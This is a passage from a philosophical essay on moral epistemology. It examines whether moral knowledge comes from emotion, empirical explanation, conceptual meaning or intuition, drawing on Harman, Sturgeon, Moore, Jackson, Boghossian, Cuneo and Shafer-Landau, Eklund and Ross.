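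Michael Milona replied in 2023 that reasons for an emotion are really reasons for some related attitude. On his account, when you search your memory, you are checking whether you have reason to *cultivate* guilt about the kind of thing you did. If he is right, the search does not show that guilt, unlike sight, needs reasons. Chudnoff thinks the difficulty remains, because even on Milona's account the guilt gives you a reason to investigate but does not justify believing that you behaved badly.

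A defender of emotion might say that the guilt gives you weak justification, which the search then strengthens. This is plausible if you know from experience that you rarely feel guilty for nothing. But then you are treating your guilt like a smoke alarm, and your belief rests partly on what you know about how reliable your guilt has been. To know that, you must have had some other way to tell when you had done wrong.

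Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni give emotions a more modest role: they affect how people gather and combine information. Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology suggest why this role matters and why it has limits. A woman whose employer has unfairly passed her over for promotion feels deep resentment, although at first she does not believe the decision was unfair. If the resentment lasts, it may lead her to see that it was. A man raised to believe that gay sex is wrong has decided that it is not, but still feels the old disapproval. Her feeling is a better guide than her belief and his is a worse one, but neither of them can tell this from how strong or persistent the feeling is. She has to find out how the company made its decision and ask whether it was fair, and he has to ask what could make sex between consenting adults wrong.

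### Testing moral theories as scientists test theirs

Physicists know about protons without seeing them, because protons help explain what physicists do see. In the 1980s Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon defended a form of naturalism in which moral theories can gain support in the same way. They took moral facts to be part of the natural world, able to cause events and open to empirical study. In Sturgeon's version, these facts depend on facts we can state in non-moral terms, but we cannot translate them into those terms. Biologists accept something similar about genetics, where facts about cells depend on facts about molecules but are not simply identical to them.

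Kant argued that we cannot learn moral principles from experience, because we would have to generalise from examples of right and wrong, and we would already need a principle to know which examples were which. Naturalists reply that this misdescribes how people learn from experience. Scientists begin with data and background theories, any of which may be mistaken, and look for the best explanation. Similarly, a moral inquirer can begin with moral beliefs and feelings that do not yet count as knowledge, and come to know a moral theory because it explains them best.

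Peter Railton's example of social unrest shows how the method might work. If injustice tends to cause unrest, then unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust. As McGrath points out, nobody has to *see* injustice to make this inference. Someone could learn about the unrest from crime figures.

Boyd also used naturalism to argue against a priorism. If moral facts are part of nature, it seems we must learn them as we learn other natural facts. But this does not follow if naturalism and a priorism are compatible, and Tristram McPherson and Caleb Perl have each suggested a way to combine them.

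### Does wrongness explain anything?

Harman used the burning cat in an argument that would undermine this programme. He compared someone who sees the cat burning with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's thought supports his theory only because the best explanation of why he had it includes a proton. The proton caused the trail, which reflected light into his eye. If his training and expectations could explain the thought just as well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence for protons.

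A good explanation of why you think the children are doing wrong will mention the cat, the petrol and the moral outlook you probably acquired from your upbringing. Harman argued that it does not also need to mention the actual wrongness of the act. He thought that even children who burn a cat *because* doing so is wrong are moved by their *belief* that it is wrong, so the wrongness itself is not a cause of what you see.

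Harman also compared ethics with mathematics. Numbers cannot affect our eyes either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Nobody seems to need a pure moral principle to explain an observation.

According to McGrath, Harman accepts that moral observations can test moral theories. For example, your verdict about the cat counts against any theory that permits cruelty for fun. But he denies that *non-moral* observation can ever confirm a moral belief, and the naturalists say that it can.

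Sturgeon answered with a test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have been true even if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. He applied the test to Hitler's moral depravity. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the exterminations, so his depravity seems relevant to explaining why he did.

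Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* sets out his reply about the cat. The act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel. The children might have been petting the cat, for example, and you would not have thought they were doing wrong. Your judgement therefore depends on whether the act is wrong, contrary to what Harman claimed.

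Harman's defenders will want to imagine instead that the children burn the cat exactly as before but the act is not wrong. Sturgeon can reply that this is impossible, because the cruelty guarantees the wrongness. He is entitled to say so because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts. His reply therefore helps people who already believe in moral facts resist Harman, but it gives a sceptic little reason to believe in them.

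Something can also pass the test without explaining anything. If the thermometer on your wall had not risen, the snow outside would not have melted, but the thermometer did not melt the snow. Likewise, perhaps the cruelty explains your judgement, and the wrongness accompanies the cruelty without contributing to the judgement.

This worry disappears if wrongness is identical to some natural property, since wrongness then explains whatever that property explains. Harman was not a moral sceptic and favoured a reduction of this kind. He pointed out that we can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though they never explain what we observe about any particular American. David Copp proposes, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a standard whose general acceptance in a society would best help that society meet its needs, which include physical survival, internal harmony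 and peaceful relations with its neighbours.

People who are unsure about euthanasia do not investigate which standards would best meet their society's needs. Copp explains this apparent oddity by comparing it to how people identify money. They can recognise a dollar bill at once, although few could state what makes a piece of paper a dollar bill. If they suspect a forgery, they compare it with other notes or ask an expert, and do not consult economic theory.

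This explains how someone could detect wrongness without knowing what it is. But we still have to justify the claim that wrongness consists in breaking such a standard. Observation can show that a standard helps a society survive, but whether that makes breaking it wrong looks like a question for a pure principle. Wright raises a similar problem for anyone who hopes to show empirically that torturing innocent people for pleasure is wrong. They could study the personal and social consequences of the practice, but they would also need an independent moral assessment of those consequences.

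Naturalists can reply that we test these further principles against the evidence together with the rest of the theory, as physicists test background assumptions. This reply is most convincing for claims such as Railton's, where observation might show that a society is free of unrest. It is harder to apply to the principle about promises, because it is unclear what observations would differ if promises gave people no reasons but everyone still believed that they did.

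### Does it matter whether a belief is a priori?

Timothy Williamson argues that whether moral knowledge rests on sensory evidence matters less than both sides of this dispute assume. He accepts that people can sort examples into a priori and a posteriori and will mostly agree about new ones, but he thinks the distinction does not mark an important difference in how people know things. He argues from the case of Norman, who used his imagination to conclude that all crimson things are red and that all recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

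Norman learned separately to recognise crimson things, red things and recent volumes of *Who's Who*, each from examples. Philosophers traditionally count his belief about crimson as a priori and his belief about *Who's Who* as a posteriori, but he seems to have used the same skill in the same way to reach both. Williamson concludes that experience can train the imagination as well as supply concepts or evidence. Norman's judgements depend on that training, even though he recalls no particular red object.

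Paul Boghossian replies that Norman needs empirical information to generalise from one imagined object to all objects of its kind in the case of *Who's Who*, but not in the case of crimson. Norman would lose his justification for the claim about *Who's Who* if he found out that the publishers keep changing the colour, and he would need empirical information to rule this out.

Wright thinks that colours make a poor example, because Norman might have imagined an untypical shade of crimson, so he uses the claim that all squares are diamonds instead. Norman imagines a square, turns it through 45 degrees and sees that it now looks like a diamond. To conclude that all squares are diamonds, he must not doubt that his square is typical and that any square can be turned in this way. If he did doubt it, he could settle it by reflection, and it would be silly to test cut-out squares. But if he doubted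 that his imagined volume was typical, he would have to ring the publishers or visit a library.

Williamson could respond that Norman does not need to check either assumption in advance. Wright therefore asks us to suppose that Norman is holding a real volume. It would plainly be irrational for him to conclude that every recent volume is red unless he had a reason to think this one typical. Wright can see no reason why merely *imagining* the volume should remove this requirement. If Norman were holding a real paper square, however, he could generalise from it without such a reason. I find no gap in this reply as a defence of the distinction, but it leaves a large question open.

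 Wright himself admits that our grounds for being so sure about squares can seem mysterious.

Even if Norman does not generalise, Chudnoff's hallucination test still separates the two beliefs, since only the one about *Who's Who* fails it. Experience could still undermine an a priori belief. If Norman learned that someone had drugged him before he thought about crimson, he would have reason to reconsider that belief. Bruce Russell argues that the belief about crimson rests on a claim about what is *necessarily* so, and that evidence that we cannot know such claims would cast doubt on it but not on the belief about *Who's Who*.

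If these replies succeed, we can sort moral principles by asking which discoveries would defeat them. Suppose you imagine a parent smacking a child, judge it wrong, and conclude that smacking is always wrong. If your reason is that smacking does lasting harm, a study of its effects could undermine your conclusion, just as a call to the publishers could undermine Norman's. It is hard to think of a study that would undermine the principle that it is wrong to torture innocent people for pleasure.

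If Williamson is right instead, we learn little from this sorting about how people know moral principles. You might imagine your neighbour waiting at her gate and recognise that it would be wrong to leave her there, using a sensitivity developed over years of seeing people let one another down. Your knowledge would then come neither from observing that promises give reasons nor from the meaning of "promise". Claim 4, that all knowledge comes from observation or from meaning, would be false for reasons not specific to ethics, since Norman's knowledge about crimson would also be a counterexample. This fits the view, for which McGrath cites Williamson, that any source of non-moral knowledge is also a potential source of moral knowledge.

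But we would still need a reason to trust the training. Norman's teachers showed him crimson things, and their colour helped to cause what he saw. A child's teachers show her people breaking promises and tell her that this is wrong, but if Harman is right, the wrongness has no effect on what she sees. A child whose teachers admired successful cheats could learn to imagine the neighbour at her gate just as vividly, and see nothing wrong with going to the concert.

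## Why are ought-claims not simply true by meaning?

Perhaps the child raised by admirers of cheats has failed to learn what "wrong" means, like a child who calls married men bachelors. If so, anyone who knows what the word means can know the principle about promises by understanding it. Claim 3 of the puzzle, that the meanings of the words do not settle such principles, would then be false. Philosophers have defended several forms of the idea that such principles are true by meaning. The best-known argument against it, in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), applies only to the simplest form, on which moral words can be defined in non-moral terms.

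### Moore's open question

Take the proposal that "good" means "maximises happiness". Moore's argument against definitions of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "maximises happiness".
2. Then "This policy maximises happiness, but is it good?" asks the same thing as "This policy maximises happiness, but does it maximise happiness?"
3. Nobody can seriously wonder whether a policy that maximises happiness maximises happiness.
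4. People who understand the words can seriously wonder whether a policy that maximises happiness is good.
5. So the two questions differ in meaning, and the definition is wrong.

Step 4 is easy to support. Suppose a town could make its people happiest by punishing an innocent man whom everyone hates. Someone could be sure that punishing him would have this effect and still wonder whether it would be good, without seeming confused about English. Moore thought that every definition of "good" would fail in the same way. He concluded that the word stands for a simple property which, like yellow, we can recognise but not define.

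The argument assumes that if two expressions have the same meaning, anyone who understands both can see that they do. But experts can doubt a correct definition. Timothy Williamson imagines a man called Peter who knows what "vixen" means but denies that every vixen is a female fox, because he has odd views about logic and wildlife. He thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes never existed.

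A correct definition may also be hard to recognise. For centuries people used the word "know" without noticing that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, as when you read the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, treat the gap between justified true belief and knowledge as a truth about the concept of knowledge that was far from obvious before 1963. Perhaps Moore's question about "good" seems open only because nobody has yet noticed the right definition. Moore's defenders can reply that philosophers have proposed definitions since antiquity and none has closed the question. This is some evidence that no such definition exists, but it would be better evidence if philosophers had done well at defining other interesting words.

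### A definition too long to write down

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson proposed a definition that nobody could be expected to recognise. *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* divides his argument into two steps. First, Jackson argued that moral properties are descriptive properties. Then he proposed a method for identifying which descriptive property each one is.

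If two acts were alike in every descriptive respect, including their motives, effects and circumstances, it is hard to see how only one could be right. So we could in principle list every complete description that would make an act right. The list would probably be endless, but "fits a description on the list" would apply to all and only the right acts in every possible situation. Jackson held that predicates which necessarily apply to the same things pick out the same property, so he concluded that rightness is the property of fitting a description on the list. Critics reject this principle. "Has three sides" and "has three angles" necessarily apply to the same straight-sided figures, but having sides seems different from having angles.

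The list is no use to someone who doesn't know what is on it. Jackson therefore turned to the platitudes about morality that ordinary speakers take for granted. Some connect facts with verdicts, such as that breaking a promise is usually wrong. Others connect moral notions with one another, such as rights with duties, or connect moral judgements with motivation. People's platitudes conflict and change over time, so Jackson used the ones that would survive if people went on criticising and debating them. He called the result mature folk morality.

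Write mature folk morality as one long sentence M, and replace "right", "wrong", "good" and every other moral word in it with a variable for a property. Then:

An act is right = there are properties P1, P2, ..., Pn that alone satisfy M(P1, P2, ..., Pn), and the act has P1.

P1 replaces "right" throughout, and no moral word remains on the right-hand side of the definition. The definition is therefore not circular, even though it introduces all the moral words together. Similarly, a detective might say that one person hired a driver, the driver stole a van, and a third person hid the van for the first. If exactly three people fit the story, she has identified all of them without naming any.

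On Jackson's view, Moore's question can feel open because nobody has written out M or worked out which properties satisfy it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau object that constructing such a sentence falls far short of showing that moral and descriptive concepts are identical. Michael Smith worried that a network of platitudes might fit more than one set of properties, in which case the definition would not pick out any of them.

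Even if the definition is correct, it may not explain much moral knowledge. To know that a promise gives a reason to keep it, you would need grounds for thinking that the platitude about promises will survive debate. Many people once assumed that wives ought to obey their husbands, and those who abandoned this belief often did so because they came to think such obedience unfair. If we have to judge which platitudes *deserve* to survive, we are already relying on moral knowledge. Jackson can answer that folk morality includes its own standards for revision. But people who start from different platitudes and standards might then arrive at different mature moralities, and it is unclear whether they would still mean the same thing by "right".

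### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's to ought-claims. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and which the inhabitants call "water". When they say "Water is not H2O", they do not contradict our chemists, because their word refers to XYZ.

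Horgan and Timmons applied this to Richard Boyd's naturalism, on which "wrong" refers, roughly, to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. Suppose this property has to do with bad consequences on Earth, but with breaking duties on Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do. They otherwise use the word as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another.

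Suppose an Earthling says that it is not wrong to break a small promise when this makes everyone happier, and a Twin Earthling says that it is. On Boyd's theory, their words refer to different properties, so both claims may be true. But unlike the two planets' chemists, they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the causes of a community's use of "wrong" do not determine what it means. They later extended the argument to Jackson's theory, since the two planets could also arrive at different mature moralities.

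If we trust our reaction to the case, we translate the Twin Earthlings' word as "wrong" because of what they do with it, not because of which acts they apply it to. This supports claim 3, since the child raised by admirers of cheats could share our word in the same way. Janice Dowell objects that our reactions are poor evidence about a language that nobody speaks and that we aren't competent in. A naturalist can also borrow Stevenson's reply to Ayer and say that the two speakers disagree in attitude. Each then makes a true statement but opposes what the other wants people to do. This would explain why the conversation feels like a dispute, though both speakers would probably insist that the other had said something false.

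### Does understanding require agreement?

A claim can be analytic even if nobody can define the words in it. "Crimson things are red" may be an example, since it is hard to say what "red" means to someone who has never seen anything red. In *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, Boghossian therefore distinguishes two ways in which a claim might be analytic:

- A claim is Constitutive-analytic if assenting to it is part of understanding it, so that someone with no disposition to accept it does not fully understand it.
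- A claim is Basis-analytic if it is analytic in the now familiar sense, that understanding it is enough to justify believing it.

Boghossian argues that a modified version of Moore's argument shows that moral judgements have no reductive definition. He thinks it also shows that principles such as "It is wrong to torture people for amusement" are not Constitutive-analytic, but that a different argument is needed to show that they are not Basis-analytic.

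The modified argument relies on motivational internalism, the view that making a moral judgement necessarily involves some disposition to be moved by it. On this view, if you judge that it would be wrong to go to the concert, you must have some inclination to stay away, even if you go anyway. But you could judge that going would fail to maximise happiness without being moved at all. The two judgements therefore differ, and "wrong" does not mean "fails to maximise happiness". The same reasoning applies to any descriptive definition, however long, because someone could apply it and remain indifferent. This version of the argument does not depend on whether a question *feels* open, so it can allow for doubting experts and unobvious definitions.

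The same idea also counts against Constitutive analyticity. A sadist might avoid what he calls wrong, feel guilty when he does it, and blame others who do, yet not think that torture for amusement is wrong. He uses the word with its usual connection to motivation and blame, and we seem to understand him. If assent to the principle that such torture is wrong were part of understanding it, he could not hold this repellent moral view, because he would not understand the claim he was rejecting.

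Internalism is controversial. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother and yet feel no inclination to go. Externalists such as David Brink think that someone can sincerely make moral judgements without caring about them, and that these judgements usually move people because most people want to do what is right. Internalists often reply that the connection holds only for people who are rational and free of conditions like depression. But a utilitarian might claim that a fully rational person would also be moved by the judgement that an act fails to maximise happiness. Jackson can reply differently, because he included the connection with motivation among the platitudes. To refute him, Boghossian would have to show that someone could judge that an act has the property that fits the whole network and still not be moved, and Jackson can deny that this is possible.

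The conclusion about Constitutive analyticity does not depend on internalism. If Peter can understand "Every vixen is a female fox" while rejecting it, it is hard to see why anyone who understands the principle about torture must accept it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau agree that a person can deny such a principle without incoherence, even though they think it is a conceptual truth. It is harder to say whether understanding the principle could be enough to *justify* believing it.

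### The moral fixed points

Non-naturalists have usually relied on Moore's argument, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who are non-naturalists themselves, hold that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths. They call these claims moral fixed points. One is that it is pro tanto wrong to break a promise simply for convenience when another person is relying on it. "Pro tanto" means that the wrongness counts against breaking the promise, though something else might outweigh it. Other fixed points concern killing for recreation, humiliating people for pleasure, and helping those in distress when helping is very easy.

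These claims are restricted to beings like us in a world like ours. If people who were killed came back to life soon afterwards, killing them might not be even pro tanto wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are unsure whether there are such exceptions, but they add the restriction to be safe.

They take concepts to be abstract ways of thinking about things, with natures of their own, that do not exist only in people's heads. A claim is a conceptual truth if the nature of its concepts guarantees it. They think it is part of the nature of the concept *wrong* that anything that satisfies the concept *recreational slaughter of a person* also satisfies the concept *wrong*. They reserve "analytic" for sentences that are true solely because of what their words mean, so they deny that conceptual truths are analytic. But they also think that adequately understanding the concepts in a fixed point is enough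 to know it, which would make it Basis-analytic in Boghossian's sense.

They give four marks of a conceptual truth:

- It is necessarily true if it is true at all.
- It helps fix what counts as a subject matter, as "God is a perfect being" arguably does in theology.
- Denying it tends to bewilder people who have the concepts.
- People can know it a priori, simply by adequately understanding its concepts and how they are related.

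Cuneo and Shafer-Landau regard these marks as good evidence, not proof. Quine's worry that we cannot tell analytic sentences from firmly accepted ones applies to the third mark, bewilderment at denial. You would be bewildered if a friend denied that the Earth existed last week, but the concept of the Earth does not guarantee that it did. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can exclude this example because it is neither necessary nor a priori. The fourth mark, being knowable simply by understanding, would be better evidence, but the two sides disagree about whether moral principles have it.

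Quine's worry also affects Boghossian. If nobody can separate the analytic from the obvious, it is no clearer that a moral principle is synthetic than that it is analytic. According to Chudnoff, Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is true purely in virtue of its meaning. But he can still ask what justifies someone in believing the principle about torture, and whether understanding it would be enough, even if no sharp line separates analytic sentences from synthetic ones.

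The second mark raises a different problem. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that a system of norms counts as moral only if it includes a *sufficiently wide range* of the fixed points. Swinburne's *How to Define 'Moral Realism'* (2024) similarly defines a morally good action partly in terms of a system of principles that includes "almost all" of certain fixed points. But a system could then leave out any one of them and still be a morality, so this requirement does not show that each fixed point is a conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that someone who rejects only a few is an incompetent moral thinker to that extent. This claim needs a separate argument, since a person can be wrong about a subject without being incompetent with its concepts.

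Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, argues that the same marks support fixed points about knowledge. One of his examples is the factivity condition, that a person can know only what is true. This is plausibly a conceptual truth, but it doesn't prescribe what to believe. The moral fixed points, by contrast, are supposed to be conceptual truths that also prescribe how to treat one another.

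### What if nothing is wrong?

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, people who deny that anything is wrong have some conceptual deficiency. This seems harsh on J. L. Mackie, who wrote fluently about morality and argued that moral claims are false. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that a deficiency need not be a confusion. A person may lack the concept, grasp it badly, or fail to acknowledge what it obviously implies, perhaps because they are impressed by an argument like Mackie's. Stephen Ingram argues that the charge of deficiency still casts doubt on the view, and Kyriacou (2017) replied to him in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*. A broader notion of deficiency is easier to apply to Mackie, but we can infer less from it about whether he understands the word "wrong".

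Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, explain why sceptics like Mackie may not have a deficient grasp of moral concepts. They imagine a Christian who thinks that a faith must include the claim that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. She may be right about Christianity, but it is still not a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because no concept can guarantee that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, Evers and Streumer accept at most that *if* anything is wrong, it is wrong to kill people for recreation. Mackie could agree with this and still deny that anything is wrong.

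We can infer that Fred is acting wrongly from the claim that recreational slaughter is wrong and the fact that he is engaging in it. We cannot infer this from the conditional claim and the same fact unless we also know that something is wrong, which we cannot learn from concepts.

Evers and Streumer argue that the claim that unmarried men are bachelors does not need a similar "if" because the concepts *bachelor* and *unmarried man* are identical. Once there is an unmarried man, nothing more is required for there to be a bachelor. But for an act of slaughter to be wrong, they think, there must also be such a thing as wrongness.

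Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can deny this. They already hold that a fixed point can be true even if there is no property of wrongness, because it concerns which concepts an act satisfies. On this reply, being the slaughter described is enough for an act to satisfy the concept *wrong*, just as being an unmarried man is enough for someone to satisfy the concept *bachelor*.

Evers and Streumer anticipate the reply and introduce an anti-moralist, who has a concept they call *wrong-anti*. It guides his conduct and blame just as *wrong* guides ours, but he takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from killing for recreation. When we say that he should use our concept instead, he answers that we should-anti use his. If nothing in the world beyond the killing is needed for a concept to be satisfied, his principle seems to have the same standing as ours. Most non-naturalists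 would say that wrongness is real and wrongness-anti is not, but then the truth of moral principles depends on more than concepts.

In later work with John Bengson, published in 2023 and 2024, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau extended their talk of natures from moral concepts to moral reality. They hold, roughly, that it is part of what wrongness itself is that acts of certain kinds are wrong. They can therefore reply to the anti-moralist that the anti-moralist's concept may correspond to nothing real. But then someone who understands both that concept and the moral one still has to find out which of them corresponds to something real. Unless she can learn this too from understanding the concepts, her understanding cannot by itself explain how she knows that killing for recreation is wrong.

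### Is it the correct concept to use?

Boghossian's argument against Basis analyticity begins from a similar thought. Suppose the meaning of "wrong" includes a verdict about torture, so that understanding the word is enough to entitle someone to apply it to torture for amusement. We can still ask whether this is the correct concept to use in evaluating what people do.

A quadrilateral is by definition a figure with four straight sides, so anyone who understands the concept is entitled to apply it to every square. You might find the concept useless, but you could not object that squares don't deserve it, because calling a figure a quadrilateral doesn't recommend or condemn anything. Calling an act wrong, however, condemns it. If the concept of wrongness applies to torture by meaning alone, then using it to evaluate acts amounts to accepting that torture merits condemnation, and we need a reason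 to accept that.

The question matters for words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. Philosophers say that these words express thick concepts. "Unladylike" is another example. In 1900, anyone who understood the word knew that whistling in the street was unladylike, but understanding it gave nobody a good reason to think that women ought not to whistle. A woman who saw this could refuse to use the word at all.

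"Wrong" and "ought" express thin concepts, which evaluate without describing. Boghossian concludes that such a concept consists only of its role in evaluation and contains no verdicts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that "wrong" is much more like a thick term than many philosophers have believed. They extend Philippa Foot's point that the concepts *rude* and *just* limit which acts could count as rude or just.

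A. N. Prior's invented connective "tonk" shows why a rule built into a concept need not justify anything. One rule allows you to infer "A tonk B" from A, and another allows you to infer B from "A tonk B". From "It is raining", you can therefore infer "It is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, "The moon is made of cheese". Someone who knows both rules understands "tonk" as well as anyone can, but that understanding doesn't justify her in believing that the moon is made of cheese.

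Chudnoff discusses two explanations of why understanding a moral claim might justify believing it. The first, which he associates with Christopher Peacocke, is that if a principle is implicit in what defines a sound concept, beliefs based on understanding the principle are guaranteed to be true. The concept has to be sound, but nobody has to know that it is. But the anti-moralist could say the same about *wrong-anti*, and understanding the two concepts would not tell us which of them was sound. The second explanation is that you cannot be blamed for believing something if you cannot consider it without believing it. This would work only if understanding the principle at least pushed people towards believing it, and moral disagreement suggests that it often does not.

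One objection to Boghossian is that he has changed the subject, because even if we ought not to use a concept, claims involving it can be true, and people can know them by understanding them. It was true in 1900 that whistling in the street was unladylike. So perhaps understanding does teach us that torture is wrong, and whether to evaluate acts by their wrongness is a separate question. I think this is a fair point about the word "wrong", but it does not solve the puzzle about what we ought to do. Understanding the word gives us the verdict about torture only if that verdict is part of the meaning of "wrong", and in that case we still need to know whether we ought to avoid what is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau acknowledge a version of this problem when they ask why anyone should care about morality instead of "schmorality", a rival system without some of the fixed points. They leave the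 question unanswered and correctly point out that every moral realist faces it.

McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, argue that questions about which concepts we should use are normative, so asking about concepts instead of acts raises the usual difficulties about normative knowledge. Boghossian can accept this, since his argument requires only that we can sensibly ask such questions. Whether we can sensibly ask them is less clear than it looks, because "correct" is also a normative word.

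### Rival oughts

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) develops this problem into a general challenge for realists. Suppose another community uses a word, "ought*", to decide what to do and to criticize people, exactly as we use "ought". But "ought*" refers to something different, so that some acts we ought to avoid are acts we ought* to perform. Each community's claims are true in its own language.

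A realist who thinks that some ways of living are really better than others will want to say that one community is getting things right. But it may be that we *ought* to be guided by "ought" and *ought** to be guided by "ought*". The realist seems to want to ask a further question that neither word can express, and it is hard to say what that question is.

Readers of Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth case tend to think that words with the same practical role have the same meaning, so that the two planets really disagree. Eklund asks what would follow if words could share that role and still refer to different things, which this reaction seems to exclude. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a related case of rival evaluative communities and accepts that both may express mind-independent truths. On this view, the remaining problem concerns action rather than truth or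 reference. You could know both what you ought to do and what you ought* to do, and still have to decide what to do.

This creates a difficulty for Boghossian's conclusion about thin concepts. If "ought" has only an evaluative role, and that role does not determine which acts the word applies to, then he must explain what does. He could instead say, as Ralph Wedgwood does, that the role does determine this, in which case there are no rival oughts. But he would then have to explain why someone who fully understands the role cannot work out from it alone which acts she ought to do.

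## Can it be reasonable to believe an ought-claim because it seems true on reflection?

If understanding the words does not justify you in believing that a promise gives a reason to keep it, something else must. The traditional candidate is intuition. You consider the principle, it seems true, and you believe it for that reason. Defenders of intuition have to explain what this seeming is and why it is a good reason for belief.

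### Evident to a mature mind

The British intuitionist W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, held that we know several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, without proof. An act that keeps a promise is prima facie right, meaning it would be your duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. If you promised to drive your neighbour on Thursday, you have a prima facie duty to do so, and you would still have it if you had to stop and rescue a toddler instead.

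Ross thought it self-evident that keeping a promise is prima facie right. He meant that this is evident, without proof or further evidence, to someone who has reached "sufficient mental maturity" and given it enough attention, not that everyone sees it at once. Ross compared this with arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. In the same way, she sees that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and eventually that keeping any promise is prima facie right by its nature. Ross thought both cases involve the same trust in reason, so we have no grounds for trusting it in mathematics and distrusting it in ethics.

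Ross was much less confident about verdicts. You never know everything about an act that might matter, since its effects will reach many people. Even if you did, you would have no principle for weighing a promise against the good you could do by breaking it. He compared the weighing to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, and said the result is only probable opinion. On his view, you know that your promise counts in favour of driving her, but not that driving her is your duty.

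Ross admitted that he could not prove the principle to readers who did not already know it, and could only ask them to reflect again. The appeal to maturity is risky because, if rejecting the principle is enough to make someone immature, no disagreement could ever count against it. A mathematics teacher can test a pupil's maturity by setting her other problems, but it is harder to find a test of moral maturity that people with different moral views would accept.

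Robert Audi's refinement makes disagreement easier to explain. He counts a claim as self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. But you can have this justification without being justified in believing *that the claim is self-evident*. According to Chudnoff, this is how Audi allows people to doubt a self-evident claim, argue about it, or lose their justification for it when they meet misleading evidence.

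An example from Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, shows how someone could miss a justification she has. A man in New York sees a fox, but he is convinced that the city has no foxes, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. He has good visual evidence that the animal is a fox, but he ignores it because of his theory. Similarly, a philosopher who is convinced that only consequences matter might ignore the justification that her understanding of promises gives her.

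Audi also suggests that understanding a claim can take a lot of reflection. But Chudnoff points out that you can't reflect on a claim unless you understand it well enough to think about it. So Audi must have some further kind of understanding in mind, and we can ask whether that understanding is justified. If reflection gives you a new conviction about why promises matter, that conviction needs justification as much as the principle did.

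A more basic problem is that Audi's self-evident claims are what we have been calling analytic claims. If Boghossian's argument that moral principles are not analytic succeeds, they are not self-evident in Audi's sense either, and Audi's explanation of how people can doubt self-evident claims does not apply to them. Ross's principle might still be *intuitive* in Boghossian's sense, meaning that we can justifiably believe it partly because it seems true when we consider it, and not merely because we understand it.

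### Belief, inclination or experience?

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you could stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Boghossian says that pushing him may vividly seem wrong to you while you hold back from judging that it is, in case you have overlooked something. When you finally make the judgement, you base it on the earlier seeming. There are similar seemings in language. Most people who first read "The horse raced past the barn fell" find it ungrammatical. Once they notice that it could be about a horse that someone raced past a barn, it suddenly seems fine, though the words are the same.

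George Bealer argued that a claim can seem true to someone who does not believe it, so David Lewis was wrong to take intuitions to be beliefs. Bealer's best-known example is an axiom of early set theory, which says that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, such as the set of all red things. The axiom is false, because it implies that there is a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and that set would contain itself if and only if it did not. Bealer knew this and so did not believe the axiom, but it still seemed true to him.

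The example does not refute the view that an intuition is an *inclination* to believe. Timothy Williamson says that when he considers the axiom, he is aware only of an inclination to believe it, which he resists because he knows better. Huemer (2007) replies in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* that you could be so sure an appearance was illusory that you had no inclination to believe it. Williamson could answer that the inclination is still there but something stronger overrides it, as when a person at a funeral suppresses an urge to laugh.

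Huemer's other argument is that we can be inclined to believe things that do not seem true. A man may be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven merely because he wants to go there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* adds that someone might be inclined to believe a claim in order to fit in, or to annoy her parents. Intuitions could still be a special kind of inclination to believe, but it is hard to say what distinguishes them except that they arise because the claim seems true.

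The dispute matters because an inclination looks like a poor reason for belief. Philosophers gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because it seemed to them that someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock does not know the time. Boghossian asks why a mere inclination to disagree should have been enough to overturn a well-established theory. The inclination may have come from a better theory that people hold without realising it, but an unspoken theory does not automatically override an established one. People also seem to have an unspoken theory of motion, on which a bomb dropped from a moving plane falls straight down, and we keep the physics when the two conflict.

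The bomb example is awkward for Boghossian too, because it presumably also *seems* to people that the bomb will fall straight down. He acknowledges he still has to show that seemings justify belief where inclinations do not.

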